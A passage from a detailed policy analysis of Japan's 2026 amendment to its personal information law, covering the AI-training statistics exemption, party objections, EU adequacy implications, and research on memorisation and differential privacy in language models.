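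The Centrist Reform Alliance objected more narrowly, to the sharing of sensitive data. This was consistent with the Commission's own idea of matching the rules to the risk, since the Alliance judged the risk to be greater for a psychiatric record than for a grocery receipt. It had support from medicine. The national federation of medical societies expressed grave concern to the Commission in 日本医学会連合's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026).

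The Communists also feared what companies would do with the data. After the final vote, Akahata warned that companies might divert or abuse people's medical histories, criminal records and beliefs, or use them for discriminatory profiling. It also called the new fines inadequate. Stronger enforcement could in principle address these concerns about harm, but not the objection in the party's editorial.

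### Profiling

Critics wanted rules on inferring people's beliefs and other sensitive facts from their behaviour, but the Act contains none. For example, a supermarket that profiles its customers might conclude that a shopper is Muslim because she buys halal groceries, and a news site might guess a reader's politics from the articles he opens.

The gap comes from how the APPI treats sensitive information. A company needs consent to acquire sensitive information such as a customer's religion, but the Commission's general guidelines do not count information as sensitive if it merely suggests a sensitive fact, as a record of buying religious books does. A supermarket that infers its customers' religion from their shopping can therefore argue that it does not need their consent, even though it would need consent if it asked them directly.

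The statistics exemption could widen this gap if training a general model and applying it to customers count as separate activities. Unless the Commission's low-risk rules exclude such analysis, a developer could use shared records to train a model to link shopping habits with beliefs. A retailer could then apply the model to records it already held, without needing the exemption.

The government responded to concerns about profiling by citing the ban on improper use. That ban might help a job applicant whom an employer rejects because of a guess about her religion. It would probably not help a customer who has kept her faith private at home and starts receiving advertisements for religious goods there, because the inference itself harms her, whether or not anyone treats her worse.

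The consumer groups complained that scoring people and guessing their attributes create new kinds of violation. Akahata reported that Daimon called for binding rules on AI. Neither the complaint nor the call changed the bill, and both committees asked only for further study.

The lower-house request refers to "high-precision" profiling, according to a summary by the law firm 三宅法律事務所. If a future law kept that wording, it would leave out some of the most harmful methods, because inaccurate inferences can do damage just as accurate ones can by exposing real secrets. For example, a lender that wrongly infers a serious illness from someone's purchases may refuse a loan to a healthy applicant, who has no idea why.

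Writing a good rule is still difficult. An online bookshop that recommends a second book on Buddhism to someone who bought the first is making a kind of inference, and few customers would want the shop to ask permission. The law could be limited to sensitive inferences that a company records or uses to make a decision about someone, but the Diet had no such proposal to vote on.

### Sanseito's objection

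Sanseito opposed the amendments on grounds of economic security and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data and the systems that process it. Among other things, the party worried that businesses linked to foreign intelligence services could use the new rules to obtain data about Japanese people.

Besides giving assurances about security and transfers abroad, the government said it would withhold state data if providing it would harm the public interest, according to the law firm 三宅法律事務所.

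The government's statement that the exemption does not relax the rules on transfers abroad is accurate but incomplete. Japan keeps its special conditions for foreign recipients. But before the Act, the general consent rule in Article 27(1) also applied when a Japanese hospital gave records to a foreign developer, and the exemption removes that rule for both foreign and domestic recipients. The transfer rules also depend on where the recipient is, so a hospital that gives its records to a software company in Tokyo makes a domestic transfer even if a foreign intelligence service controls the company. The transfer rules therefore do not address Sanseito's concern about who is behind a company.

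Sanseito and the Communists voted the same way on the privacy bill but would have trouble agreeing on a replacement. On 9 June 2026 an upper-house committee passed a separate bill to amend the economic security law. Akahata reported that Sanseito, the LDP and several other parties voted for it, while the Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against. In its headline, Akahata accused the bill of following the United States and violating personal information. Sanseito was willing to give the state a larger role in economic security, which the Communists saw as another threat to privacy.

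### The October plan for notice to the state

By October 2026 the government was planning a measure closer to what Sanseito wanted. It would amend the economic security law to make organisations with large datasets notify the state before passing sensitive personal data to a third party, according to InfoQuest, citing Kyodo News. The government aims to submit the bill to the ordinary Diet session in 2027.

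The plan covers medical histories, locations, financial transactions, genetic data, and biometric data such as fingerprints and facial recognition data. The duty to notify would depend on how much data an organisation holds, and Kyodo's sources expected it to apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. It would also cover data they store with an outside cloud service or data centre. An expert panel was to begin discussing the details in late October, including penalties for organisations that evade the duty.

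The reason is national security. Foreign actors could use AI to search large datasets for ways to monitor or blackmail people, including those who take part in important decisions. This danger exists largely regardless of whether a developer produces only statistics, because a hostile government that obtained a hospital's patient files could use them to learn about an official's illness.

The list also differs from the APPI's sensitive category. A person's location and bank transactions are not sensitive personal information under the APPI, but they can reveal where an official sleeps and whether he is in debt. The reported list does not mention creed or criminal record, which the APPI treats as sensitive.

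The government was also considering whether to assess transfers and decide which to allow, mainly on security grounds. That would be a change of approach, since it had rejected certification for the statistics exemption a few months earlier. If the new plan becomes law, a large hospital might be able to share patients' records with an AI developer without their permission, but might have to notify the state and wait for its approval. A small clinic could fall below the threshold and share its records without asking patients or notifying the state.

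The plan would change very little for critics who care about consent. The state would learn about a transfer in advance, but patients would have no new right to refuse it. Critics who distrust the state might even like the plan less, since the government would learn who holds the country's most revealing data.

A second proposal could help show who is behind a company. News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities* reports that on 26 October the government gave an expert panel its plans for a law requiring people and organisations that act for foreign governments to disclose their activities. Lawmakers had asked about such a register during the debate on the privacy bill. A hospital could use it to identify a developer that openly works for another government, but a developer working for an intelligence service would have a strong reason not to register.

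## Foreign commentary and the EU's recognition of Japanese privacy law

News outlets abroad mostly presented the 2026 Act as Japan setting consent aside to help its AI industry. Lawyers writing for foreign companies more accurately described a limited exemption in a law that also adds duties and fines. Some commentators thought Japan was moving away from the EU, which has let personal data flow freely to Japanese businesses since 2019. The European Commission has not commented publicly on how the Act affects that arrangement. The Commission is unlikely to end the arrangement soon, but it may well want limits on how Japanese companies use the exemption for data from Europe.

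### News reports and specialist analysis

Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026), a Turkish report that cites Kyodo News, says the law lets companies use sensitive information "without consent" to support AI in Japan. It says this applies only to statistical analysis and AI development, but omits that the AI development must itself count as statistics creation. Sim's *Japan Relaxes Data Protection Rules to Accelerate AI Innovation*, published on a British technology site, describes a shift from a consent-based model to a more flexible one and mentions critics' fears for privacy.

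*Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI* (2026), from the Catalan site apd.cat, went furthest. It called the new system "presumed consent", with permission granted by default, and said it brought Japan closer to the United States. Presumed consent usually means that silence counts as a yes but anyone can still say no, as with organ donation in some countries. Japan has dropped the consent requirement for one purpose only, and most adults have no right to refuse. The label therefore overstates both how much data the change covers and how much say people have over it. The American comparison is also weak because, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) points out, Japan has a single general privacy law, which is closer to the EU's approach than to the American mix of sectoral and state laws.

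The two articles for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body, are more careful. Nakazaki called the bill a targeted package rather than a wholesale rewrite, and thought it more useful to ask which rules would loosen and which would tighten than whether Japan was moving towards Europe. Tanaka and Wachi, in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, labelled the exemption "deregulation" but stressed the bans on repurposing data and passing it on. They also described the right to stop the use of facial data as unconditional, but it has exceptions.

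Other firms chose their emphasis to suit their clients. In *Japanese Cabinet Approves APPI Amendments*, the American law firm Fisher Phillips told businesses about "meaningful opportunities" to use larger datasets, along with the new disclosure duties. PwC Legal Japan warned of increased risk from fines in the subtitle of its August note. A foreign manager who read only one of these could reasonably conclude that the law had become looser or stricter, depending on which one it was.

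These lawyers were explaining what companies should do, so they had little reason to ask whether the Diet should have passed the law. The journalist Sakamaki (2026) did raise that kind of question in *Japan data protection overhaul may test PPC's authority to regulate*, writing that the bill came after heavy industry lobbying and compromises, and tested Japan's commitment to privacy. Foreign academics and campaign groups have said little, and no foreign privacy regulator appears to have published an assessment of the Act.

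By October, attention had moved to the detailed rules. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reported that the draft would require each data-sharing deal to be disclosed on a web page that names both parties and that search engines can crawl. This requirement is harder to reconcile with the account of Japan abandoning privacy, and it got much less coverage.

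### Errors in foreign reports

Several English-language digests got basic facts wrong. *Japan Amends APPI to Allow AI Training on Sensitive Data Without Consent*, published by the American compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions, reported that the Diet had enacted the law on 14 April 2026. Elsewhere, the site dated the government's approval to 12 April. In June, its *Japan APPI AI Training Exception Clears Lower House* correctly stated that the bill was not yet law but gave the wrong date for the lower-house vote. Its verification note described all its sources as "dead".

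A company that believed the April briefing could have immediately started sharing customer records, breaking the old consent rule, which is still in force.

The most common substantive error is treating pseudonymisation as a condition of the exemption. The site listed it as one in its June briefing, and Global Law Experts, a legal directory, described the test as "strict pseudonymisation". The Thai agency InfoQuest similarly reported that the data had to be in a form that did not identify anyone. But pseudonymisation is not among the conditions that Baker McKenzie listed from the bill, and according to 三宅法律事務所, the central dispute in the Diet was over sharing medical histories with names and addresses included.

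These writers most likely confused the finished statistics with the records used to produce them. The records can be information about an individual, even though the statistics must not be. The reports are partly right, since the government expects senders to remove plainly unnecessary names, and many datasets will probably arrive without them. But the sender judges whether names are necessary.

| Reported claim | Source | What is correct |
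|---|---|---|
| The Diet enacted the law on 14 April 2026 | Tech Jacks Solutions | The Diet passed it on 10 July 2026 |
| The lower house passed the bill on 10 June | Tech Jacks Solutions | It did so on 26 May |
| October 2026 is a sensible working date for implementation | Tech Jacks Solutions | The cabinet must bring the main provisions into force by 16 July 2028 |
| Companies must pseudonymise data first | Tech Jacks Solutions, Global Law Experts | The Act imposes no general duty to do so |
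| Companies must carry out an impact assessment | Tech Jacks Solutions | This is not a condition of the exemption |
| The exemption is for statistical research, not commercial uses generally | Tech Jacks Solutions | There is no research test, so a retailer forecasting its sales can qualify |

### How EU law would treat the same projects

Much of the coverage contrasted Japan with Europe on the mistaken assumption that companies in Europe always need consent to use personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR requires every use of personal data to have one of six legal bases, such as consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its reasons.

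The three retailers in the earlier example might therefore be able to pool their records in Germany without asking customers. They would have to pass that balancing test, tell customers about the project and generally let them object. The GDPR also treats statistics as compatible with a company's original purpose for collecting data, as long as the company applies safeguards. Under Article 89, it must use data that no longer identifies people if that would be enough for the statistics. For ordinary shopping data, neither system is simply stricter about consent. In Japan, the retailers would not need to justify the project or hear objections, but they would have to name their partners publicly, and the recipient could not reuse the records for anything else.

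The gap is much wider for sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using information about health, religious beliefs and similar matters unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. A developer could invoke it for a patient's own blog about her illness, but not for a neighbour's post about it. Japan's old rule made a similar distinction, but the 2026 Act allows developers to collect both.

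Another exception in Article 9 covers research and statistics, but only under an EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. A hospital in Lyon cannot give named patient records to an AI developer just because the two have signed an agreement and published a notice. A hospital in Osaka may be able to do so under the 2026 Act if the project counts as statistics creation and needs the names.

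The two laws also differ on how statistical results may be used. Under Recital 162 of the GDPR, the results must be aggregate data, and nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person. The Japanese definition includes the first limit but does not explicitly include the second. This matters for the fraud model that Japanese business groups want to train on pooled records, because its purpose is to flag individual payments. A European bank would probably have to justify such a model as a legitimate interest rather than as statistics. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, so the difference is smaller than it looks, and Japan's Commission could still add a similar limit through its low-risk test.

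### Changes in EU law

Tech Jacks Solutions described Japan as moving in the opposite direction from the EU, which it said was tightening its rules on AI training data. The EU has been loosening some of its data protection rules too.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will let organisations reuse patient records for health research, including to train algorithms, without each patient's consent. Most of the rules on reuse apply from 2029. EU lawmakers evidently agreed with Japan's government that individual consent is impractical at this scale, but they require more safeguards in its place. A developer needs a permit from a public body and must work inside a secure system. It receives anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if it can show why that is necessary. Patients can generally opt out. Japan's exemption requires no permit and gives patients no opt-out.

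In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also permit leftover sensitive data in training sets if the developer had tried to avoid collecting it and removed whatever it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. These conditions closely resemble what Japan's Commission asked of OpenAI in 2023. The 2026 Act goes further because it lets developers collect public sensitive data that they need, while the European proposal would only excuse them for failing to keep such data out.

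A separate proposal, the Biotech Act, would create a single legal basis for clinical trials. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, welcomed this in March 2026 but wanted strong safeguards and clear responsibilities, according to Europrivacy.

### How the EU reviews and withdraws adequacy decisions

An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without extra safeguards. The Commission adopted its decision for Japan on 23 January 2019, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). The decision covers transfers to private businesses, so a French hotel group can send guest records to a partner in Kyoto much as it would to one in Madrid.

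The foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Freshfields' *Adequate for now* explains in connection with the United Kingdom, but its law does not have to be identical. To adopt a decision, the European Commission makes a proposal, gets an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and needs the approval of member states' representatives, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

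The EU reviews its adequacy decisions at least every four years. Under the 2019 decision on Japan, which ProteusCyber's *Periodic review of the adequacy finding* reproduces, EU officials meet the Japanese regulator for the review and can ask about information from any source, including civil society groups and the media. Japan's bar federation could therefore take its complaints about the exemption to EU officials.

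The European Commission published the first review on 4 April 2023. According to the European Commission staff report, Japan had by then significantly amended the APPI twice since 2019. The review found that the arrangement was working well but noted relatively low enforcement by the Japanese regulator, according to Global Data Review's *Japan adequacy agreement review shows greater policy alignment*. On a four-year cycle, the next review is due around April 2027. The exemption may not have taken effect by then, so reviewers could have to judge the statute and the Commission's rules without any record of how companies use them.

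If protection falls below the standard, the GDPR requires the European Commission to suspend, amend or repeal the decision as far as necessary, and to hold talks with the country about fixing the problem. The Commission could exclude one kind of data or use without ending the whole arrangement. The European Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to withdraw a decision, but only on the ground that it exceeded its powers.

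The EU's Court of Justice can also strike a decision down, as it did in 2015 and 2020 to two arrangements with the United States, after complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. Good relations between Japan and the EU would not prevent a similar case. If Japan lost its decision, EU companies could still send data there, but they would need another safeguard, usually standard contract clauses with each Japanese recipient, and would have to assess Japanese law themselves.

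### The extra rules for European data

Japan obtained the 2019 decision partly by adopting Supplementary Rules, which bind businesses that receive data from the EU under it. Their main requirements are to:

- treat information about sex life, sexual orientation and trade-union membership as sensitive;
- keep to the purpose for which the business received the data;
- send data on to another country only with informed consent or equivalent protection, with a few exceptions;
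- treat data as anonymised only if nobody can reverse the process.

The Supplementary Rules' limit on purpose may conflict with the exemption. If the Kyoto hotel wanted to share its guest records with an AI developer that forecasts tourism, it could share its Japanese guests' records, because the exemption lifts the APPI's own limit on purpose. For the French guests, the Supplementary Rules would still restrict the hotel to the purpose for which it received their details, presumably to provide a room. It is unclear which rule would prevail.

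Japan's Commission could resolve this by excluding European data from the exemption, or by including it only after pseudonymisation. South Korea has done something similar. Its privacy law has a special exemption for pseudonymised data, and one of its supplementary rules limited how that exemption applied to data from the EU. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), Korea later wrote the limit into its general law, so it now protects everyone.

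Japan would not have to take that second step. If it changed only the Supplementary Rules, a French tourist's hotel booking could have more protection than a Japanese patient's medical history. The EU may ask only for better protection for Europeans' data, although some critics in Japan hope it will force changes to the exemption.

### Could Japan lose the decision?

Commentators have mostly hinted at this risk rather than argued that it is real. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) wrote that the amendment moved Japan "further from EU alignment", but didn't discuss the adequacy decision's terms. The general concern was serious enough to members of the Diet that the lower-house committee asked for consistency with the GDPR.

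The best argument that the decision is at risk is that Japanese hospitals will be able to share sensitive data on looser terms than the GDPR allows. EU reviewers also consider whether a country's regulator is independent and effective, so Sakamaki's point about lobbying and the earlier finding of low enforcement could matter to them. In the decision's favor, the Act strengthens the Commission's powers and limits what recipients can do with shared records.

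Recent reviews suggest that the European Commission prefers to adjust these arrangements. When British law changed, the Commission extended the UK's decisions by six months to assess the changes and then renewed them until the end of 2031, according to CADE's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*. Unlike the UK's decisions, which the Commission had to renew or let lapse, Japan's has no expiry date and continues unless someone acts. The July 2026 review of Korea was also favourable, but it is a less reassuring precedent for Japan because Korea had tightened its restrictions on pseudonymised data, while Japan has created an exemption that can cover names.

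The EU has been trying to widen its recognition of Japanese privacy law. In the European Commission's *Joint press statement* (2025), its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, and the Japanese regulator's chair, Satoru Tezuka, welcomed the end of talks on extending the recognition to universities and research. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the cabinet approved the bill, both sides welcomed this again in the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) and promised to intensify talks on the public sector. Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister defending the bill in Tokyo, co-chaired the meeting, but the statement does not mention the bill.

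That is the European Commission's most recent known statement on Japan's adequacy decision, and it came before the Diet passed the Act. The Commission's list of adequacy documents, which runs to 23 July 2026, contains nothing on Japan after the 2023 review. The EDPB's *Statement 2/2026 on the first review* (2026), published on 10 November, is about South Korea, but its file name includes "japan", which could mislead anyone searching for a newer verdict.

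EU officials may be silent because they are waiting for the Commission's rules or for the next review, so their silence does not show approval. But they were still seeking a wider arrangement after the bill was public, which would be odd if they expected to end the existing one. Japan's regulator also has good reason to avoid a break with the EU, since secure data transfers between countries are central to the global strategy it issued six days before the cabinet approved the bill (Personal Information Protection Commission, 2026). A change to the Supplementary Rules therefore seems much more likely than withdrawal of the EU's recognition, at least until companies start using the exemption and someone in Europe has grounds to complain that data was misused.

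## Does training an AI model turn personal data into statistics?

Training does not by itself turn personal data into statistics. Some trained models contain nothing that anyone could trace to a person, but others can reproduce parts of the records they were trained on, and a developer may not know which kind it has built until it tests the model. AI development qualifies for the statistics exemption only if its product describes a large body of data and is not information about individuals. In a paper of 1 October 2026, the Commission's secretariat described the product as statistics or an AI model with no remaining link to specific people.

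### The objection and the government's reply

In both houses, expert witnesses who wanted stronger protection said that training a foundation model is not anonymisation. 三宅法律事務所 summarises their reasoning without naming them. They argued that a model trained on personal information does not automatically stop being personal information once training ends, because someone might still recover parts of the data from the model or work out that a particular person's record was in it.

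The government replied that the risk was extremely low because the result has to be more general than anonymised data. For example, an anonymised purchase file still has a row for each shopper, though nobody can tell who the shopper is, while a table of sales by region has only regional totals.

That is a good argument about tables. For AI models, the government described what the law requires, while the witnesses described what training does, and both can be correct. A developer whose model can reproduce a patient's record has not met the requirement, but the requirement does not itself prevent the model from reproducing it. The risk is low only if developers can tell whether they have complied.

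The government also offered two safeguards. The Commission's rules will require measures against restoring the source data, and anyone who improperly restores personal data from the results already breaks the APPI's ban on improper acquisition. That ban targets people who set out to recover data, so it may not cover a hospital receptionist who asks a chatbot an ordinary question and gets another patient's diagnosis.

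### What a model keeps from its training data

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters. During training, software has the model predict the next word fragment in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished file does not contain the text in readable form, so searching it for a patient's name would find nothing.

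A model's parameters also don't have room for all the text it was trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion word fragments, or about 60 terabytes of text, which is over 400 times the size of the model. Most of what the parameters hold has to be patterns that many documents share, such as grammar or the usual symptoms of flu.

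But a model can also learn a passage closely enough to reproduce it when someone supplies the opening words. Researchers call this memorisation. It is more likely when the passage appears many times in the training data, or when the developer trains the model repeatedly on a small dataset. The passage exists only as a tendency spread across the parameters, but that probably matters little to a person whose address a chatbot reveals.

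Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It is sometimes possible because models tend to fit their training data a little better than other similar data. This can be harmful even if the model never reveals the record. If a developer trained a model only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, anyone who found out that a man's record was in the training data would also know his diagnosis.

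Watanabe and colleagues point out that the old APPI did not clearly settle whether having a trained model counts as holding personal data. The 2026 Act also gives no test for deciding whether a file of parameters contains information about individuals.

### What recent studies found

Researchers have known for years that memorisation can expose personal details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

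More recent work shows that memorisation varies widely between books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen models whose parameters are public, measuring how likely each was to continue a passage from a book word for word. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would reproduce a passage of around 40 words at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

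The study suggests that a model trained on a broad crawl of the web will rarely memorise an illness that someone mentioned once on a blog, because most people's medical histories, unlike Harry Potter, are not all over the internet. The people most exposed are those whose names appear on many websites, including people arrested for crimes and victims of crimes. A person's arrest or experience as a victim is sensitive personal information, so the risk is concentrated on some of the people the law is most meant to protect.

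In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li and colleagues found that memorisation was common in models adapted for medical use, and significantly higher than earlier studies had reported for general text. This was true of further training on medical texts, on standard medical test questions, and on real clinical data that included more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Some of the memorisation was useful, such as accurate recall of clinical guidelines, and some was harmless boilerplate, but the models also reproduced sensitive clinical content.

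The evidence on membership inference is more favorable to the government. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on more than 20 billion word fragments of web text, then applied one of the strongest known membership inference tests. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would correctly pick the training text less than 70% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. For many individual texts, the test's result was no more reliable than chance.

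This result warrants caution because the largest of these models was far smaller than leading commercial systems, and because an average is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people. A test that fails for nearly everyone may still work for a patient with a very rare disease, whose record is unlike anyone else's.

"Extremely low" therefore reasonably describes the risk to an ordinary person whose details appear once in a huge web crawl, but not the risk to a patient whose hospital supplies a few thousand records for a medical chatbot.

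### Which stages of AI development could count

Building a chatbot takes several stages, and Watanabe and colleagues think developers should check each one separately against the definition:

| Stage | Their view |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large mass of text | Probably statistics creation |
| Fine-tuning (further training) to add general knowledge of a field | May qualify |
| Fine-tuning on one person's tastes, history or characteristics | May fall outside |
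| Training on people's ratings of the model's answers | May qualify if the ratings are anonymised and about general quality, but perhaps not if the model learns a particular person's preferences |
| Looking up documents while answering a question, or handling personal details in a user's prompt | Needs a different legal basis |

This is a sensible reading of the statute, but it sorts the stages by what the developer wants the model to learn. The studies suggest that memorisation depends more on the data, including how much there is and how often it repeats. Fine-tuning a model on hospital notes to teach it general medicine may qualify under the lawyers' approach, but Li and colleagues found a lot of memorisation in this kind of training.

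Their reason for accepting pre-training also has a weak point, because the knowledge of the world that a model learns includes a good deal about specific individuals. They say pre-training teaches a model language patterns, grammar and knowledge of the world, and does not create information about specific individuals. But a general-purpose chatbot can usually give a living prime minister's birthplace, and under the APPI a fact about a living, identifiable person is personal information even if everybody knows it.

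### Privacy-enhancing technologies and their costs

Several technologies can reduce these risks. The descriptions below follow 三宅法律事務所's account of those raised in the Diet, with the main drawback of each added.

| Technology | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that one person's record barely changes the result | Lower accuracy, especially for small groups |
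| Secure computation | Analyses data while it stays encrypted | Much more computing time, and specialist software |
| Federated learning | Each organisation trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model | Every participant needs compatible records, equipment and staff |
| Synthetic data | Uses invented records with similar statistical properties | Rare cases may disappear, and invented records can come too close to real ones |
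| Masking and filtering | Software detects and blocks personal details going into or coming out of a model | It misses some details and blocks some harmless text |
| Unlearning | Makes a trained model forget particular data | Extra work, and it is difficult to prove that the model has forgotten |

Secure computation and federated learning mainly protect records while developers are using them. With federated learning, ten hospitals can train a model together without sharing patient files. They might not need the statistics exemption, unless the model updates they share count as personal data. But the finished model may memorise a patient's record about as well as one trained the ordinary way, so these two methods do not resolve the witnesses' objection on their own.

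Differential privacy does address it, with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer trains one model with a patient's record and another without it. The guarantee limits how much more likely any given result can be in one case than in the other. The limit is a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance for failure, where ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, so the record makes almost no difference. An ε of 2 allows about 7.4. Smaller values give more privacy but need more noise.

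The noise distorts figures for small groups more than figures for large ones. Suppose a pharmacy chain publishes each branch's monthly sales of a medicine after randomly moving each figure up or down by about 5. The change hardly matters for a branch that sold 4,000 packs, but a branch that sold one pack could be listed as selling 6 or minus 3. This protects the buyer but makes the figure useless. A researcher studying a disease with eight patients in a prefecture would have the same problem.

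Differential privacy has considerably reduced the performance of language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, at an ε of 2. Google found no detectable memorisation of the training data, but reported in *VaultGemma* (2025) that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee also applied to each stretch of 1,024 word fragments rather than to each person, so the model could still learn a fact that appeared in many different stretches. Protecting a patient with twenty years of hospital visits would require a guarantee that covered all her notes together, which would take more noise.

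The law firm 三宅法律事務所 recommends layering several methods: removing names before sharing, adding protection during training, filtering the output, and checking afterwards for ways to identify people. This is good advice because each method leaves gaps that another may cover. The government told the Diet that Japan is technically strong in this field, and that the Commission would study how well the methods work and how to encourage companies to adopt them. The Act does not require developers to use any particular method.

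### A model that forecasts regional demand

The retailers' umbrella forecast, from the example near the start, is close to an ideal case for the government. The model takes in a branch, a date and a weather forecast and outputs a number of umbrellas, so it cannot output a shopper's name. If it has a few thousand parameters and was trained on data from several million shoppers, it can hold very little about any one of them.

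The remaining danger is in very small groups, such as when a medicine has only one regular buyer at a branch. The developer can deal with that by not forecasting any product with fewer than, say, 20 buyers, or by adding noise. The retailers would lose little from either measure, because a forecast based on so few people has little commercial value.

However, a model this simple may not need personal data. Each chain could add up its umbrella sales by branch and day and give the developer only the totals. Totals for large groups are already statistics, so the chains could share them without customers' consent and without the exemption. They would need individual records only for a more complex model, such as one that uses each shopper's purchases last month to predict a branch's sales next month.

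The government's premise that the product is harmless is easiest to accept for simple forecasts, but companies have the least need to share individual records for those. Projects that do need the records tend to use larger models and more detail about each person, which makes the premise harder to verify.

### A chatbot that repeats a patient's record

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors' notes to a developer, which uses them to fine-tune a chatbot that helps other hospitals write discharge summaries. A doctor elsewhere types a patient's name, and the chatbot replies that the patient was treated for depression in 2019. The reply has three possible explanations, with different consequences.

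The chatbot may have looked up the fact in a connected database. Looking up a person's file doesn't count as creating statistics, so the exemption doesn't cover it, no matter how the developer trained the model.

The model may have memorised the note. The output is then information about an individual, and the developer can hardly say the model has no remaining link to specific people. If the developer licenses the model to other hospitals, it may also be passing on personal data, which Article 30-2(10) restricts. Watanabe and colleagues raise this possibility and say the bill does not expressly address it. They say the answer would depend on how much of the source data remains in the model and whether anyone could restore it.

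Or the chatbot may have made the answer up. Language models make up plausible answers, and depression is common enough that some of them will be right. The training records would not have leaked, but the doctor could not know that, and the patient could suffer the same harm as from a leak.

The hospital must decide whether the exemption applies before it sends the notes, but nobody can check whether the model has memorised one until the developer has trained it. The hospital could argue that Article 30-2(5) depends on the recipient's purpose, which was to learn general patterns, so the transfer was lawful even if the model memorised a note. This seems the better reading, but it would leave the patient's diagnosis in the model.

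It is also unclear how much memorisation the law allows. The statutory definition gives no threshold, and on a strict reading a single memorised record would disqualify a model trained on a million records. That would probably exclude nearly every general-purpose chatbot, since they can all produce facts about living people. The provision on collecting public sensitive data would then be of little use to companies that crawl the web for training text. The government implied that some risk is acceptable by using the phrase "extremely low", but it did not give the Diet a figure.

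### What the upper house asked for

The third point of the upper-house resolution concerns AI models that identify people or infer sensitive information. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 takes it to mean that deleting names from the input is not enough, and that developers should also test what the finished model can output. The resolution does not state this duty explicitly, but it is hard to see how else a developer could take account of the risks.

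The reference to inference goes beyond the witnesses' objection about anonymisation. A model can guess from a woman's shopping that she has diabetes without having processed her record, because it has learned how diabetics tend to shop. Even the strictest standard on memorisation would not prevent accurate guesses of this kind. Differential privacy wouldn't either, because it hides the contribution of each record but deliberately preserves the general pattern.

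### How to test the premise

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) proposes a legal test for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It says authorities should judge models case by case, and that a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it or obtain that data through questions, considering all the means they are reasonably likely to use. Japan's Commission could adopt a similar test, and the upper-house committee asked for an interpretation in light of foreign laws, but applying it would require evidence about particular models.

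One way to get the evidence is to add fictional patient records to the training data. The developer adds, for example, 1,000 that resemble the real ones, trains the model, and has an outside laboratory count how many it reproduces. Testing a second model trained without them shows how many matches were lucky guesses. The developer can publish the results without putting real patients at risk. It would have to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning and include unusual records as well as typical ones.

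Even if the model reproduces none of the 1,000 planted records, it could still reproduce some patients' records. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 3,000 people in a dataset of 1 million patients. If the model reproduced none of 100,000 planted records, that figure would fall to about 30.

Developers could run such tests now, before the exemption takes effect, on models built from records that patients have agreed to share. If carefully built medical models reproduced almost none of the planted records, the government's reply would be convincing for hospitals as well as retailers. If they reproduced even 1%, a model trained on the records of 1 million patients could reproduce those of about 10,000 of them.

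## Should medical records be shared with names attached?

The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the Diet that most medical AI projects don't need patients' names. Members disagreed about whether the law should require hospitals to remove names before sharing records. The 2026 Act prohibits a hospital from sending names only when the project plainly doesn't need them and the hospital could easily delete them. The hospital itself decides whether those conditions are met.

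### The exchange of 12 May 2026

In the lower-house committee, a member of the Centrist Reform Alliance asked whether a hospital could hand over medical histories that had never been public as "raw data", with names and addresses still attached, without asking the patients. The government said it could, provided the recipient used them only for statistics creation, according to 三宅法律事務所. The answer applies to nearly every hospital in Japan, because public hospitals in principle follow the APPI's private-sector rules, as the Commission explained in September 2025 slides.

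Alliance members repeatedly demanded that hospitals delete names and addresses before sharing records. Matsumoto replied that this is easy with structured data, but much of the data is unstructured, and a uniform duty to delete names in advance would heavily burden hospitals.

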